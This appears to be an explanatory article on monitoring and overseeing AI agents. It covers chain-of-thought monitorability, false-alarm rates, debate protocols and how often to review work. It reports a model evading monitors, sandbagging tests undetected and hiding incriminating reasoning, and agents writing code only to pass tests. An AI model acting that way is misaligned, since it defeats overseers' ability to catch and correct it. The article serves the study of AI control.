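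Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to help create an industry standard with "thoughtful technical specifications". Such a standard would have to specify how to count reasoning steps. The researcher Fabien Roger proposes treating a model as reasoning mainly in text if it never performs more than 100,000 serial operations in a row without passing through readable words. Roger counts about 400 operations in a forward pass of GPT-3, so this limit would allow 250 loops. The formula of Sheffield and colleagues gives one pass a depth of about 8,000, based on GPT-3's 96 layers, vectors of 12,288 numbers and window of 2,048 tokens, so the same limit would allow only 12 loops.

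### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on 3 September, states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and that testing found no sign of Astra hiding reasoning in unrelated text. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

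The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disputes that inference in *Astra is hard to monitor*. He argues that written reasoning can help with the harmless-looking parts of a harmful task, so the risk extends beyond what a model could do without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues similarly warned in 2025 that a chain of thought might contain only benign reasoning even on a hard task.

The cause of the decline is also in dispute. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* lists several contributing factors. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, many of which developers have to supervise. They are also better at reasoning about their own reasoning and can do more without words. OpenAI's researchers attribute the decline to this general rise in ability rather than to loops or direct training pressure on the chain of thought.

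Mowshowitz doubts that ability explains the whole drop, because it is larger than earlier trends implied. OpenAI's earlier findings give this doubt some support. Models had struggled to control their chains of thought, and additional training had made them worse at it, whereas Astra's control improved during reinforcement learning. Astra controlled 60.9% of chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's explanation would be worse news, because a company can undo a mistake in training but is unlikely to stop making its models more capable.

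The monitor OpenAI uses in practice reads the model's actions and their results as well as its chain of thought, and Korbak reports that such monitors still work reliably. Within OpenAI, the monitoring system pages staff who can stop the work. The UK AI Security Institute could not complete its own tests of how well monitoring works when Astra acts as an agent. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to its system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. In the card, OpenAI also promises not to accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new evidence of alignment, but it does not specify the limit.

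### Five false alarms for one flaw

Someone still has to act on what a monitor flags, and in long work most alarms may be false. Suppose an agent's work has 500 steps, one of them flawed, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of correct steps. The 499 correct steps would produce about five false alarms. If the monitor has a 90% chance of flagging the flawed step, only about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

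| False alarms per correct step | False alarms in the whole job | Share of alarms that are real | Chance that 500 flawless steps raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 15% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 64% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, an overseer who rejected every job with an alarm would discard nearly all flawless work. The ratio of false alarms to real ones rises as agents improve. If only one job in ten contains a flaw, reviewers will see more than 50 false alarms for each real one, and they may stop checking alarms closely.

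A second checker can recheck only the flagged steps. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent, it cuts the false alarms from five to 0.05 on average, but the chance of catching the flaw falls from 90% to 81%. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a correct but unusual step may look wrong to any checker.

False alarms matter less when responding to them takes little effort. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with many false alarms is useful if the developer can have the model try the action again. But if a specialist needs 20 minutes to investigate each alarm, the five false ones take 100 minutes.

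### Flaws that neither side can find

An overseer can also search for the flaw instead of checking every step. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, one AI system defends an answer and another attacks it. Suppose they disagree about a 500-step calculation. The defender says both halves are correct, the critic picks the half that contains the mistake, and they divide that half again. After nine rounds, or 20 for a million-step calculation, a single step is left, and a person has to judge only that step.

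The method fails if the critic cannot tell which half to choose. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which both sides know that an argument contains a flaw but neither can find it. The problem had arisen naturally in debate experiments.

For example, suppose that x is the product of two very large primes, but the defender claims that x is prime. The defender divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. Both sides can quickly verify that x is not prime, so they know that at least one of these claims is false. To choose the right range, the critic would have to find a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for such numbers.

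The critic can then only guess, and in the 500-step calculation, a critic who guesses at every division finds the flaw about once in 500 debates. An earlier remedy requires the defender to write out a complete argument that answers every objection in advance, but this loses the main advantage of debate, which is that the two sides expand only the part in dispute.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the critic an easier job. The critic, called the estimator, only has to state how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The defender, called the prover, chooses which part to examine next and must commit to whether the estimator's probability for that part is too high, too low or about right.

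Suppose a prover splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, which is consistent with rejecting the whole claim. If the prover splits one part into ten more, the estimator can give each of those a 99% chance. To benefit, the prover would have to find a part whose estimate is wrong and know whether it is too high or too low, but it knows no more than the estimator about which part is false.

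In each round, the prover's average reward is

weight × direction × (new probability − old probability),

where the old probability is the estimator's earlier figure for the claim under examination, the new one is what its estimates for the parts now imply, and direction is +1 if the prover called the old figure too low and −1 if too high. If the estimator first gave a claim 90% and its new estimates imply 60%, a prover that called 90% too high gains 0.3 times the weight. The estimator loses the same amount. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of the new probability. The weights grow from round to round, so an honest prover that loses early rounds to a lying estimator can win back more than it lost once the lie comes out.

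Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any dishonest prover, even one that uses obfuscated arguments, there is an estimator that prevents it from gaining on average and needs not much more computation than the prover. An honest prover can count on winning only if it can answer every subquestion it divides the problem into and its argument is stable.

Stability limits how much small doubts about the parts of an argument can affect its conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. For example, suppose that two thirds of studies find that a drug works. At least a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. The probability of that is at most 4 × ε, so ρ is 4.

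A calculation in which every step must be right is much less stable. If one of ten steps, chosen at random, contains an error, each step has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but the result is always wrong. So ρ is 10, the highest possible value for ten parts. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of times the prover divides the problem. With three divisions into ten parts, that is about 64 debates if ρ is 4 and 1,000 if ρ is 10, as many as there are pieces to check. The method therefore helps little with long chains in which any error makes the result wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and keep this kind of debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence.

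The theorem also has practical limits. In the construction, the estimator's computation grows with 2³ᵠ for q parts, a factor of about 33,000 for five parts and a billion for ten. The construction also requires the true answers, so it proves that a good estimator exists but doesn't provide a way to train one. The guarantee covers average rewards, so individual verdicts can be wrong. Systematic errors in human judgment remain an open problem. The July 2026 version corrects a mistake in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

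### How often to stop and check

An overseer who can tell good work from bad must still decide when to check it. Operators of large computers face a similar choice about when to save a long program's progress, because if the program crashes, they can restart it only from the last saved copy, or checkpoint. Saving more often reduces the work lost in each crash but takes more time.

Let C be the time a review takes, M the mean working time between failures and T the interval between reviews. Reviews cost C/T hours per hour of work. Failures happen 1/M times per hour, and each destroys half an interval on average, so

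overhead ≈ C/T + T/(2M).

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

T = √(2 × C × M).

John Young published the rule in 1974. If a review takes 0.2 hours and the mean time to failure is 10 hours, the best interval between reviews is √4, or 2 hours.

| Hours between reviews | Cost of reviews | Cost of lost work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 2.5% | 42.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 25% |
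| 2 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| 8 | 2.5% | 40% | 42.5% |

An overseer who picks an interval half or twice the ideal length loses only another five percentage points, so a rough estimate of M is good enough. More reliable agents need less frequent reviews, but a fourfold rise in the mean time to failure, to 40 hours, only doubles the ideal interval, to 4 hours.

The rule assumes that a failure is obvious at once, as a crash is, but an agent that misreads a file usually keeps working. If the mistake is found only at the next review, the whole interval is lost instead of half of it, and the best interval becomes √(C × M), or 1.4 hours, with an overhead of 28%. If each review catches only half of the mistakes, a mistake survives for two intervals of work on average. The best interval then falls to one hour and the overhead rises to 40%. No interval helps with a mistake that every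 review misses. Saved copies may also contain the mistake, so the overseer has to work out how far back to go.

If an agent's hazard rate rises as its history fills with earlier errors, reviews should become more frequent as the work goes on. If half of the jobs have a mean time to failure of 2 hours and the other half 50 hours, the best review intervals are about 54 minutes and 4.5 hours, so a single schedule suits neither group.

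Restarting an agent from a checkpoint may also not help, because agents in METR's tests tended to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. A computer that crashed because of a random fault will probably get past the same point on the next try, but a restarted agent may well go wrong again until someone changes its instructions. Returning to a checkpoint also can't undo a sent email or a payment, which is a reason to schedule reviews before such actions as well as at set times.

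### Checking steps or checking results

Checking only the final result takes less work than checking every step and raises fewer false alarms. One test with a false-alarm rate of 1% rejects one flawless job in a hundred, whereas checking each of 500 steps at that rate rejects almost every flawless job. But a test of the result gives little information about where a failed job went wrong, and a correct result does not guarantee correct steps. In one of Dziri and colleagues' experiments, most of GPT-3's correct answers to multiplication problems followed faulty working. An agent can also pass a faulty test with code written only to pass it, as Vaid's agents did, and a reviewer who reads the code is more likely to notice.

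Correct steps do not guarantee a correct result either. If MAKER ran its procedure with 19 discs, a reviewer who checked each move against the procedure would find no errors, but a reviewer who looked at the finished puzzle would see the tower on the wrong peg. When a result takes years to appear, as with a long-range forecast, reviewers can judge only the steps.

The choice also matters when the check is used in training. Outcome-based training rewards only the result, while process supervision rewards features of the reasoning, such as valid steps or an approved style. Korbak and colleagues think that process supervision could make models reason more safely and help with tasks whose results are hard to judge. But it may also teach a model to write reasoning that looks good and no longer reflects how it decides, which would make the chain of thought less useful to a monitor.

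OpenAI accidentally let graders see the chains of thought of recent models during some of their reinforcement learning. Anthropic had made the same mistake with models including Claude Opus 4.6. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research examines OpenAI's evidence that its mistake did not damage monitorability, and mostly agrees with the company's analysis.

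A developer can keep a monitor's verdicts out of the reward and use them only to catch bad behaviour. Korbak and colleagues warn that even then, engineers who use the monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks may, over many training runs, select for models whose misbehaviour it does not detect.
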